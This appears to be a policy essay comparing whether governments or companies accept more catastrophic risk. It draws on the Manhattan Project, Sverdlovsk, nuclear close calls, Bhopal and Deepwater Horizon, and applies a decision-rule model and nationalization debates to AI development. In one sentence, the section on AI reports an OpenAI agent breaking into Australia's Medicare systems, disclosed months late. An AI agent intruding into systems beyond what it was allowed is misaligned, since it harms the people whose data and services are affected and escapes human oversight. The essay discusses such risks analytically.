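The physicists compared how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains even at the most dangerous temperature, which no bomb could have produced in a large enough volume of air. Where the physicists were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger.

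The best-known figure for the risk they were willing to take comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes this passage, while Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. He also said Compton had not seen the calculations.

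If Compton did set that limit, it was strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. A bomb that shortened the war by even a few days could have saved more lives than that. The limit looks less strict if we also count everyone who would never have been born.

Very few people had any say in the decision. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that the scientists may have been biased because they wanted their country to have the bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. Teller, Konopinski and a colleague set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. The government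 declassified it in 1979 (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has used the episode as a warning about an AI race with China, saying that the physicists thought they might ignite the air and tested the bomb anyway. This is unfair to the physicists, because those who did the calculations were already convinced the test was safe. But Bethe's "impossible" sounds more certain than the 1946 report, which called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental evidence.

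Ord doubts that the scientists' process was reliable enough for such a decision. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory badly underestimated the power of the Castle Bravo bomb because they wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing, even though they had spent much longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project should have asked a separate team to study the ignition problem independently, and another to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. The project could have done both without giving up secrecy.

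### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and drifted south over houses and a ceramics factory. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, and sheep died of anthrax as far as 50 kilometers away. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 that banned biological weapons.

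The government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated hospital records. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11, nine days after the leak. The civilian authorities then worked hard to contain the outbreak and vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But they also put up posters warning residents about meat, although the anthrax had spread through the air.

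Even experts abroad believed the false explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had examined the evidence for the CIA, told the US Senate in 1989 that it supported the Soviet account. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and believed the KGB and the military had lied to him. Meselson's team visited the city soon afterwards, and its maps of the victims and the wind disproved the Soviet account.

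The laboratory's mistakes endangered the people who ran it. The official list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19 and five from the army base next door. Even so, the program continued, and the Soviet Union opened a new plant in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain of anthrax three times as lethal. Yeltsin promised pensions to the victims' families in 1992, but Wampler and Blanton reported in 2001 that survivors had apparently never received the promised increase.

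### Close calls with nuclear weapons

No country has set off a nuclear explosion by accident, which is probably the best evidence that states can manage an extreme hazard. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether the United States owed its record to good management or luck.

Sagan compared two theories. High reliability theory holds that an organization can run a dangerous system with almost no accidents if it has backup equipment, maintains strict discipline and learns from its mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, notes that chemical plants, deep-water drilling and nuclear reactors also have such built-in risks. If normal accident theory is right, some of the danger comes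 with the technology, whoever owns it.

Using declassified files, Sagan found a series of close calls that fitted normal accident theory better. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm at other bases in the region. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at a base in Wisconsin, so pilots there got the signal to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

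Safety measures sometimes created new dangers. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the base still existed if communications failed. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. If the plane had hit the radar, or one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, US commanders might have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

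Sagan also found that officials had learned less from such incidents than they could have, partly because people covered them up. Twenty years later, in *On the Brink*, he still thought American nuclear policy too often assumed accidents would not happen.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 3.6 percent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. A yearly risk much higher than that is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from the record whether the true figure was 1 percent or one in a million.

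### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

Companies have caused accidents too, and one killed far more people than the leak at Sverdlovsk. On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tons of gas escaped over the city. The Indian government has counted more than 5,000 deaths and over half a million injuries, and campaigners believe many more died.

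The plant's managers had turned off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool, and other safety equipment was out of service. Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the business, has always said that an employee sabotaged the tank. Financial institutions controlled by the Indian government owned about a fifth of the business, so the state had a stake in both the plant's profits and its neighbors' safety.

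The 1989 settlement of $470 million was 14 percent of the $3.3 billion India had sued for, and less than $1,000 for each person killed or injured. Union Carbide could have paid more, since it had yearly sales of about $8 billion, and its shares rose on news of the settlement. It avoided paying for most of the loss because a weak legal position and years of delay had left the Indian government willing to settle cheaply.

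BP paid far more, $65 billion, for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers and released oil for 87 days. Economists valued the harm to nature at $17.2 billion, based on what American households said they would pay to prevent a similar spill. Fishing and tourism businesses also lost income. BP's payments probably covered most of the damage, and perhaps all of it. American law capped some of a company's liability at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules, but BP waived the cap under heavy political pressure.

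The prospect of such a bill did not make BP careful enough. The well was weeks behind schedule and about $58 million over budget, and investigators criticized several decisions that saved time or money but added risk. If these shortcuts had saved the full $58 million, they would have been worth taking only if they raised the chance of a $65 billion loss by less than about one in 1,100. BP's managers must have thought the added risk was smaller than that, or never compared the savings with the risk.

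The US government shares some of the blame for the spill. The agency that inspected offshore rigs also collected the royalties from drilling, so strict inspections could reduce the money it brought in. After the spill, the government gave these jobs to separate agencies.

### Why the records are hard to compare

Governments do much of the most dangerous work. The United States tested hydrogen bombs near inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands, which no company has done. A simple count of accidents could therefore make states look worse than companies even if states took more care.

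Comparing the accident rates of governments and companies involves what economists call a selection problem, because the two differ in which activities they choose as well as in how safely they run them. Suppose a government weapons laboratory has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and a company running the same laboratory would have a 4 percent chance. If a company's ordinary chemical plant has a 0.1 percent chance, the laboratory will have 20 times as many accidents on average, even though the government runs it at half the risk a company would.

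Whether to correct for differences in the work that states and companies do depends on the decision. Someone choosing who should run an existing laboratory would want to compare owners doing the same work. But someone choosing who should decide whether to build the laboratory should count a state's willingness to do such dangerous work against it. For example, the Sverdlovsk leak would have been prevented by better filters, but also if the Soviet Union had kept its promise not to make biological weapons.

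Secrecy can make states look safer than they are. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China collapsed during a typhoon, and the floods killed at least 26,000 people. The government kept the death toll secret for thirty years. In 1983 Soviet engineers noticed that lowering the control rods to shut down one type of reactor could briefly increase its power. The authorities neither fixed the flaw nor properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, where it contributed to the explosion in 1986.

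Companies hide failures as well. In 2002 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, admitted that it had falsified safety records at its reactors for years. But a whistleblower had reported the company to a government regulator, and several executives resigned. People in Sverdlovsk had no comparable authority to turn to, because the state that had caused the leak also controlled the police, the courts and the newspapers.

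There are also too few disasters for a reliable comparison. Without Bhopal, the companies' record in these cases would look much better than the states'. Some of the worst state failures, including Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and Banqiao, happened under dictatorships, so they may be better evidence about government secrecy than about public ownership. The American studies of power plants and water utilities have far more data and come from a democracy, but they concern risks far smaller than the end of civilization.

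### What carries over to AI

For routine precautions, the American evidence slightly favors private owners under a public regulator. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a missed water sample might be a skipped safety test or a late incident report. A regulator could probably punish a company for either more easily than it could punish another part of the government.

Hausman's explanation for safer reactors could also apply to AI companies if a safety failure stops them from selling their product. Anthropic lost sales when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable in June 2026, and a developer that expects such an order has a financial reason to strengthen its safeguards. This incentive works best when regulators can detect failures while the damage is still small. It would be weaker for a developer close to bankruptcy, or for an AI system that seemed to work well until it caused a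 catastrophe.

The Manhattan Project's scientists could answer their question with physics, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation for the chance of losing control of a system. In 2023, the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, about 17,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. An independent team of the kind Ord proposes would be useful whether a company or a government was building the system, since both would have incentives to believe it was safe.

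After an accident, people outside the laboratory need to know quickly what has happened. Doctors in Sverdlovsk lost nine days, and an AI system that had helped to spread a disease or break into hospital computers could do much more harm in that time. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet, and Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare about three months late. But no Russian leader admitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk for 13 years.

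## Which would accept more risk when offered the same gamble, a company or a state?

States and companies rarely do the same dangerous work, so their accident records are hard to compare. A hypothetical example can offer both the same gamble. Suppose a new AI system would bring the world $2 trillion of benefit if it works, but might cause a catastrophe instead. The illustrative figures below show what a company and a state would each gain or lose by releasing it.

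| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benefit | 10%, or $0.2 trillion | 50%, or $1 trillion |
| Gain at rivals' expense | $0.3 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Total gain if the system works | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | at most $0.8 trillion | 40% of the damage |

As in Ball's example, the most the company can lose is its whole value. The state here is a government that counts everything its own people gain or lose and nothing that happens abroad. This assumption is generous to the state, since politicians may care about much less.

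By the decision rule, an actor's tolerated risk is its gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from failure. If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, the state's loss is $2 trillion and the limits are:

Society: 2 / (2 + 5) = 29%

Company: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 38%

State: 1.5 / (1.5 + 2) = 43%

The state accepts more risk than the company here because it would gain three times as much but lose only two and a half times as much. If the damage rises to $50 trillion, the state's loss rises to $20 trillion, while the company's stays at $0.8 trillion.

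| | $5 trillion of damage | $50 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 29% | 4% |
| Company | 38% | 38% |
| State | 43% | 7% |

### Where the ranking reverses

The company and the state tolerate the same risk when their gains are equally large compared with their losses. That happens when the damage equals

(state's gain × company's maximum loss) / (company's gain × state's share of the damage)

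which is (1.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.4), or $6 trillion. The state accepts more risk below that point, and the company accepts more above it. Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack falls just below. If the coronavirus pandemic's $16 trillion cost to the United States were 40 percent of the world's loss, the total would be $40 trillion, and the state would tolerate a risk of only 9 percent.

Society would want both to be more careful about a catastrophe that large. The company is more cautious than society only when the damage is below $3.2 trillion. The state is never more cautious than society in this example, because its people receive half the benefit but bear only 40 percent of the damage.

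Tan's model has the same problem. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe would cost each country $10 trillion, a country that counted only its own losses would expect to gain from deploying once the prize exceeded $2.75 trillion. Tan's planner, who cares about both countries, counts $20 trillion of damage and so would need a prize above $5.25 trillion. A country can therefore bear its own losses in full and still deploy too soon.

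### Without anything to win from rivals

If neither actor could gain at rivals' expense, the company would stand to gain $0.2 trillion and the state $1 trillion. The company's limit would fall to 20 percent, and the state's to 33 percent for a $5 trillion catastrophe and 5 percent for a $50 trillion one.

The company's limit falls further because 60 percent of its original gain came from rivals, compared with a third of the state's. The damage above which the company accepts more risk than the state rises to $10 trillion, so the company is now the more careful of the two over a wider range of catastrophes. Much of its apparent recklessness in the first calculation came from competition rather than limited liability. But limited liability still stops its caution from growing with the damage, so it accepts four times as much risk as the state when the damage would be $50 trillion.

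### The inputs that matter most

The damage at which the ranking reverses doubles if the company's maximum loss or the state's gain doubles, and halves if the company's gain or the state's share of the damage doubles. The most important inputs are therefore the ones we know least about. Each row below changes one figure and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Company's limit | State's limit at $5 trillion | State's limit at $50 trillion | Ranking reverses at |
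|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 43% | 7% | $6 trillion |
| Company can lose $1.75 trillion | 22% | 43% | 7% | $13 trillion |
| Company keeps 2.2% of the benefit | 30% | 43% | 7% | $9 trillion |
| State bears 14% of the damage | 38% | 68% | 18% | $17 trillion |
| State gains $5 trillion at rivals' expense | 38% | 75% | 23% | $24 trillion |

**The company's maximum loss** is the easiest to measure, and $0.8 trillion is already out of date for Anthropic. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Having more to lose should make it more careful, but its share price partly reflects hopes for systems it hasn't released, and some of that value would disappear if it held one back. If $0.4 trillion of its value depended on releasing this system, a catastrophe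 would leave the owners only $1.35 trillion worse off than if the company had held it back, and the company's limit would be 27 percent instead of 22.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Their share started at about 7 percent and shrank over time. If the company kept 2.2 percent and had nothing to win from rivals, it would tolerate a risk of only 5 percent and be more cautious than the state about any catastrophe costing less than $45 trillion.

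But the company's decision depends on the share of the benefit it expects to keep, and that expectation may be far too high. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in technology companies' market value between 1995 and 2000 was roughly what would have been justified if they could keep 90 percent of the benefit from a burst of productivity. A company that expected to keep 90 percent in this gamble would tolerate a risk of 72 percent. Share prices could help separate new value from value taken from competitors. If a developer's market value rises by $100 billion after a release and its rivals' falls by $60 billion, investors probably think much of the gain came from the rivals.

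The state's share of the damage depends on the kind of catastrophe. The table shows how much less careful the state becomes if it bears only 14 percent, the American share of the damage from American carbon emissions. In a pandemic that killed people equally everywhere, Americans would be about 4 percent of the dead. If we count only deaths and value all lives equally, that would also be the state's share of the damage, and the ranking would not reverse until the damage reached $60 trillion. Economists could estimate the share separately for a cyberattack on banks, an engineered disease and a loss of control over AI, because each would harm different countries.

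**The state's gain at rivals' expense** is the hardest to measure because it depends largely on fear of what a rival might do. What a government gives up for an advantage is some evidence of how much it values that advantage. The United States, for example, loses export sales by restricting chips for China. But each example covers only one policy, which officials may also have other reasons to support.

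A fixed sum may not describe this fear well. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses a model by Armstrong and colleagues that instead uses a number called enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means that a developer considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A government with this enmity will accept at least a 40 percent risk of disaster, however large the disaster, if it is certain that a rival would otherwise win safely. That is above the company's limit of 38 percent, so the ranking would never reverse. If the government thought the rival had only an even chance of winning, the minimum would be 20 percent, and the ranking would again reverse at about $8 trillion.

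### A leader in place of the state

A leader who can lose only office has a capped loss, just as the company does. Suppose a successful release would be worth a quarter as much to the leader as keeping office, and a catastrophe would certainly end the leader's career. The leader's limit is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

for any catastrophe large enough to cost the leader office. This leader is more cautious than the company, but not because the state bears more of the damage. If success were worth as much as office, the limit would be 50 percent, and the leader would accept more risk than the company however many trillions were at stake.

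A leader's concern for the public partly removes the cap. Suppose the leader would find a $20 trillion loss to the country as painful as losing office, and values the country's gains on the same scale. With the original figures for the state, the leader's limit is 23 percent for a $5 trillion catastrophe and 14 percent for a $50 trillion one. The same concern would also make a chief executive more careful about large catastrophes, even if the company's owners could lose no more than before.

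### What the sums leave out

The comparison assumes that everyone knows the probability of catastrophe, but in practice people will estimate it differently, and the most optimistic may be the one who acts. Suppose the true risk is 50 percent, so both the company and the state should refuse, but each decision-maker has a 10 percent chance of underestimating it badly enough to go ahead. If five companies can each release a dangerous AI system and they err independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release one. Nick Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

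If five people instead share one decision and three must agree to the release, the chance falls below 1 percent. Either a government or a company's board might decide this way. Sharing the decision helps much less if all five rely on the same misleading tests.

A survey of many experts could provide a common estimate. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes such a survey, which would include people at the developers and help set each developer's fee for public insurance. To discourage careless or dishonest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which experts also predict how others will respond and are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This may make experts more honest, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

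These calculations also depend on nobody else running the same risk. If a rival were 90 percent likely to release an equally dangerous system anyway, the state would accept a 43 percent risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe instead of 7 percent. The company's limit could stay at 38 percent if its business would survive a catastrophe caused by someone else, because courts would make it pay only for damage done by its own system.

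Tan's proposed deposit relies on the same difference, since only the developer that released an uncertified system would lose it. To make a developer as careful as the planner who counts both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be twice what each country would lose in a catastrophe, or $20 trillion in the earlier example. Tan accepts that nobody could provide that much for a global disaster but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage unsafe releases.

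The decision rule also treats a loss ten times larger as ten times worse. That may suit companies, which Trout describes as typically indifferent to risk for its own sake, but people usually give extra weight to very large losses. Economists often represent this by assuming that doubling someone's wealth improves their welfare by the same amount whether they start rich or poor. If the state's people owned $180 trillion, roughly the wealth of American households, this assumption would lower the state's limit for a $50 trillion catastrophe only from 7.0 to 6.6 percent. The assumption could matter far more if people stood to lose everything.

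### Human extinction

Human extinction would leave no court to award damages, no treasury to pay them and no election to remove a leader. Any difference in caution between a company and a state would therefore have to come from what their decision-makers value and believe.

Those values and beliefs can change the answer a lot. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their welfare, society should use the system for 40 years, which would make incomes 55 times larger at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that as people get richer, society should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, society should not use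 the system at all under either assumption.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even larger difference. In one of their examples, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls from 45 percent to 0.28 percent when they assume that extra income loses its value faster. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the actual decision, and think these people's careers and public appearances suggest unusually little fear of extinction. This is an impression they did not measure, but it applies to states as well as companies.

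Jones's model gives some reason to expect rich founders to be cautious, because extra money is worth less to them. But AI might also lengthen their lives, and Jones finds that this could justify much larger risks even for people who care little about extra income. An elderly president might be just as tempted by a longer life.

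## Would government control of AI development bring more caution?

A government can control AI development as a regulator or as a developer. A regulator sets rules for the companies that build AI, inspects their work and can stop a release. A developer owns the laboratory or decides what it builds. People who argue about nationalizing AI often use evidence about a government in one role to predict how it would act in the other.

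A regulator gains little from the products it reviews, so it has little to lose by rejecting them. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June 2026, the company lost the sales. If the government had owned Anthropic, the officials reviewing the model would have had the same boss as the officials launching it.

Public ownership would also put the developer beyond the reach of other authorities. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No American state can impose such a law on a federal laboratory unless Congress agrees.

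### Two kinds of government reactor

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. It made the country's nuclear weapons and later both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power. Critics thought it was too easy on an industry it was trying to build up, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating commercial reactors. The reactors that made material for weapons went to what became the Department of Energy, which supervised itself.

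The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can restrain other parts of the government. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It needed the NRC's approval to restart them, and none ran again until 1988.

The weapons reactors had no outside regulator. In 1988 Congress made public a list of 30 serious incidents, some dating back three decades, at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. The federal government also owned the reactors that did have an outside regulator, though the comparison is rough because the weapons reactors were older and their work was secret. A state project can therefore keep an outside check if the legislature sets up a separate body with the power to stop the project, but the people running it would have little reason to ask for one.

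### What a public shareholding would change

Governments can also own part of a developer. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of each big AI company (*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). A month later the Trump administration was moving to take 5 percent of OpenAI, according to the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns.

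The decision rule can roughly estimate how much the money alone would matter. In the earlier example, an AI model would bring the treasury $125 billion in tax if it worked and cost it $2.25 trillion if it failed. The developer, worth $800 billion, would gain $25 billion from the benefit to society and $100 billion from its rivals. The table shows how owning shares would change the risk the treasury would tolerate.

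| What the government owns | Treasury's tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the developer | 5.4% |
| Half of the developer | 6.6% |
| Half of the developer and half of its rivals | 4.9% |

A stake in one company gives the government a share of what that company takes from its competitors. If the government owns the same share of every company, the competitors' losses cancel those gains, and the treasury becomes slightly more careful than it would be with no shares. So on this narrow point Senator Sanders's plan is better than the administration's, although neither changes the limit much.

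The political effect of government control could be larger. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the federal government used its special rights over U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The plant's workers know that the government saved their jobs. A president with similar rights over an AI developer could use them to keep a data center open or speed up the release of a popular product, and would get less credit for ordering another month of tests.

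### The case for taking over

The journalist Spencer Ackerman made a blunt case for public control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", which is a complaint about an externality. Ackerman also raises an information problem, which is that outsiders can't see into the laboratories and so can't tell whether warnings of disaster are honest or meant to impress investors.

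Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. But a company that caused less harm than that could still be sued. A developer worth $1.75 trillion can easily pay $1 billion, so the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, starts far above the bill's limits.

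Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take AI companies without paying for them and calls this "a sovereignty question", which is a claim about who should hold power. The proposed tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put defense orders ahead of other customers. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a 2025 article in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, concedes that the act may not allow outright nationalization. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and Congress removed the act's power to requisition property in 1953. The article suggests that the government could instead set contract rates that are close to confiscatory.

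This plan does little to make anyone more careful. It would justify taking control as national defense and rely partly on the military to run the data centers, which would bring in the secrecy and rivalry that can lead governments to accept more risk. Owners who expected to lose their company without compensation would also have less reason to spend money on its safety before the takeover.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a gentler proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies began with safety missions and gave in to the market. In their view, if investors abandon the companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their data centers like public utilities. Executives and investors would get no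 payout. The laboratories could then cooperate instead of repeating each other's expensive training runs, and give up trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Moving AI development into a publicly owned national laboratory is meant to reduce the incentive to take risks for a gain at rivals' expense. That is a better argument for public ownership than the size of the losses a government would bear in a catastrophe. Public ownership would also take a failing company away from owners who might otherwise release something dangerous to save it. But Congress and the president could give the laboratory a goal that favors speed over caution. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Federal ownership doesn't guarantee care either, since waste tanks have leaked at Hanford, a federally owned nuclear site.

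Much of the debate on the left is about money and power rather than caution. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI through its collective work and should own it, especially if taxpayers have to rescue the industry. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to make labor cheaper, and that nationalization would not change that. Similar reasoning applies to catastrophic risk, since a public developer that built the same systems at the same speed would create much the same risk.

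### Tabarrok's case against governments

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who fear AI should be wary of giving governments more influence over it. His reasons are that governments neglect harm that falls abroad or after the next election, compete violently with one another, and favor small, well-organized groups. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country and beyond any leader's term, so he expects governments to ignore it, as they have often ignored debt and climate change.

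The first claim, which is directly about internalizing, is right about how the loss would be divided, but Americans' own share is large enough to justify spending trillions of dollars on prevention. The point about elections has also weakened since 2024, because some forecasters now expect extremely capable AI before the next presidential election. The difficulty is getting leaders to act to prevent a loss that their own voters would suffer.

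Military competition is a stronger objection, but mainly to governments developing AI themselves. Tabarrok's main example is nuclear technology, where governments tightly restricted civilian reactors while racing to build weapons. State programs built those weapons, and would have done so even if governments had not restricted civilian reactors. A government can also restrict AI companies without starting its own military project.

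Tabarrok's example of favoritism is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a victory for environmentalists that now slows the building of clean energy. The law requires lengthy reviews, and Tabarrok writes that oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Other rules from that period worked much better. The United States removed lead from gasoline, and lead levels in children's blood fell by more than 90 percent. But inspectors can measure lead in fuel, and nobody has an equally good test for a dangerous AI model, so companies would find a vague licensing rule easier to bend.

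Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking only to the next election would trust companies that look only to the next quarter. Tabarrok answered with the example of the retiring farmer, who has a reason to protect his soil because ruining it would lower the value of his land. cousin_it replied that if politicians followed only their own interests, democracy would be pointless, since every official would obey the highest bidder. Voters do sometimes choose people who care about more than the next election, which gives some reason for hope, but those people won't necessarily run an AI project.

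Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but expect an unregulated race to go worse. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that governments might be worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, and that strong controls could lead to tyranny. Ngo's claims are about competence and power. A government could bear the whole loss from a catastrophe and still be bad at preventing it.

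About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. Matthew Barnett argued that if advanced AI would quickly end most of those deaths, a one-year pause in developing it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause just as AGI arrived would cut the risk by more than 10 points. Barnett doubted this; he put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent. A government that represented living voters might therefore refuse a long pause without being reckless.

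### Do officials know what is at stake?

Seth Herd, another reader, thought Tabarrok was judging governments too early. Herd wrote that very few officials understood the argument that AI could end humanity, so nobody had yet seen how they would respond to it. Officials care about their own lives and their children's, and might change their minds if they understood. In the decision rule, this would mean their estimate of p is too low, and better information might make them careful without changing who owns the laboratories.

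There is good evidence of confusion about AI risk. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe similar misunderstandings in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*. Policymakers they met in Washington thought the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry expected regulation to fix the problem. An adviser told them that, as of June 2025, most members of Congress did not seem to believe the companies were really trying to build superintelligence.

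Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that whether governments help depends on how and how soon they get involved. A government that treats AI as an ordinary technology, or as a race it has to win, would not help. In their view, nobody can win a race to superintelligence before researchers learn to control it, so a cautious government has to be willing to stop.

Ignorance of the dangers explains less of the US government's lack of caution in 2026 than it did in 2024. President Trump had heard the warnings by September, when he called them a hoax, and three weeks later he put an intelligence chief in charge of his task force. Officials who learn that AI is powerful may conclude that they need to get it before China does. Anyone briefing them on the dangers would have to persuade them that an American system could be dangerous too.

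### What Thierer fears

Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, opposes a government shareholding almost as strongly as full nationalization. In an essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that political control would slow innovation, reward well-connected companies, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. He says little about who would bear the harm from a catastrophe, so his essay can't settle whether states internalize the risk better.

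Thierer's discussion of regulatory capture is still relevant. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and helped to abolish it. A protected AI company would probably charge more and improve its products more slowly. It might also be under less pressure to rush them out, which would make caution easier. But a government that depended on one company would find it harder to enforce its rules by shutting that company down.

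### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought expects that merging all advanced AI work in the West into one project would reduce racing between Western developers. However, teams inside the project might still compete, and good regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

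The effect of government control on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its computer chips would add another six. It could then pause for almost a year and still finish first. But if China gained six months by pooling its own chips in response, the American lead would still be six months. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop.

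Security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A small group in control of the only advanced AI could use it to take over the country. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but it could remove them later. A company with competitors has to keep selling its services to the public to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its services only as long as its rules required. This conclusion does not depend on how much of the harm from a catastrophe the state would bear, so a state might be more careful than a company about accidents and still be too dangerous an owner.

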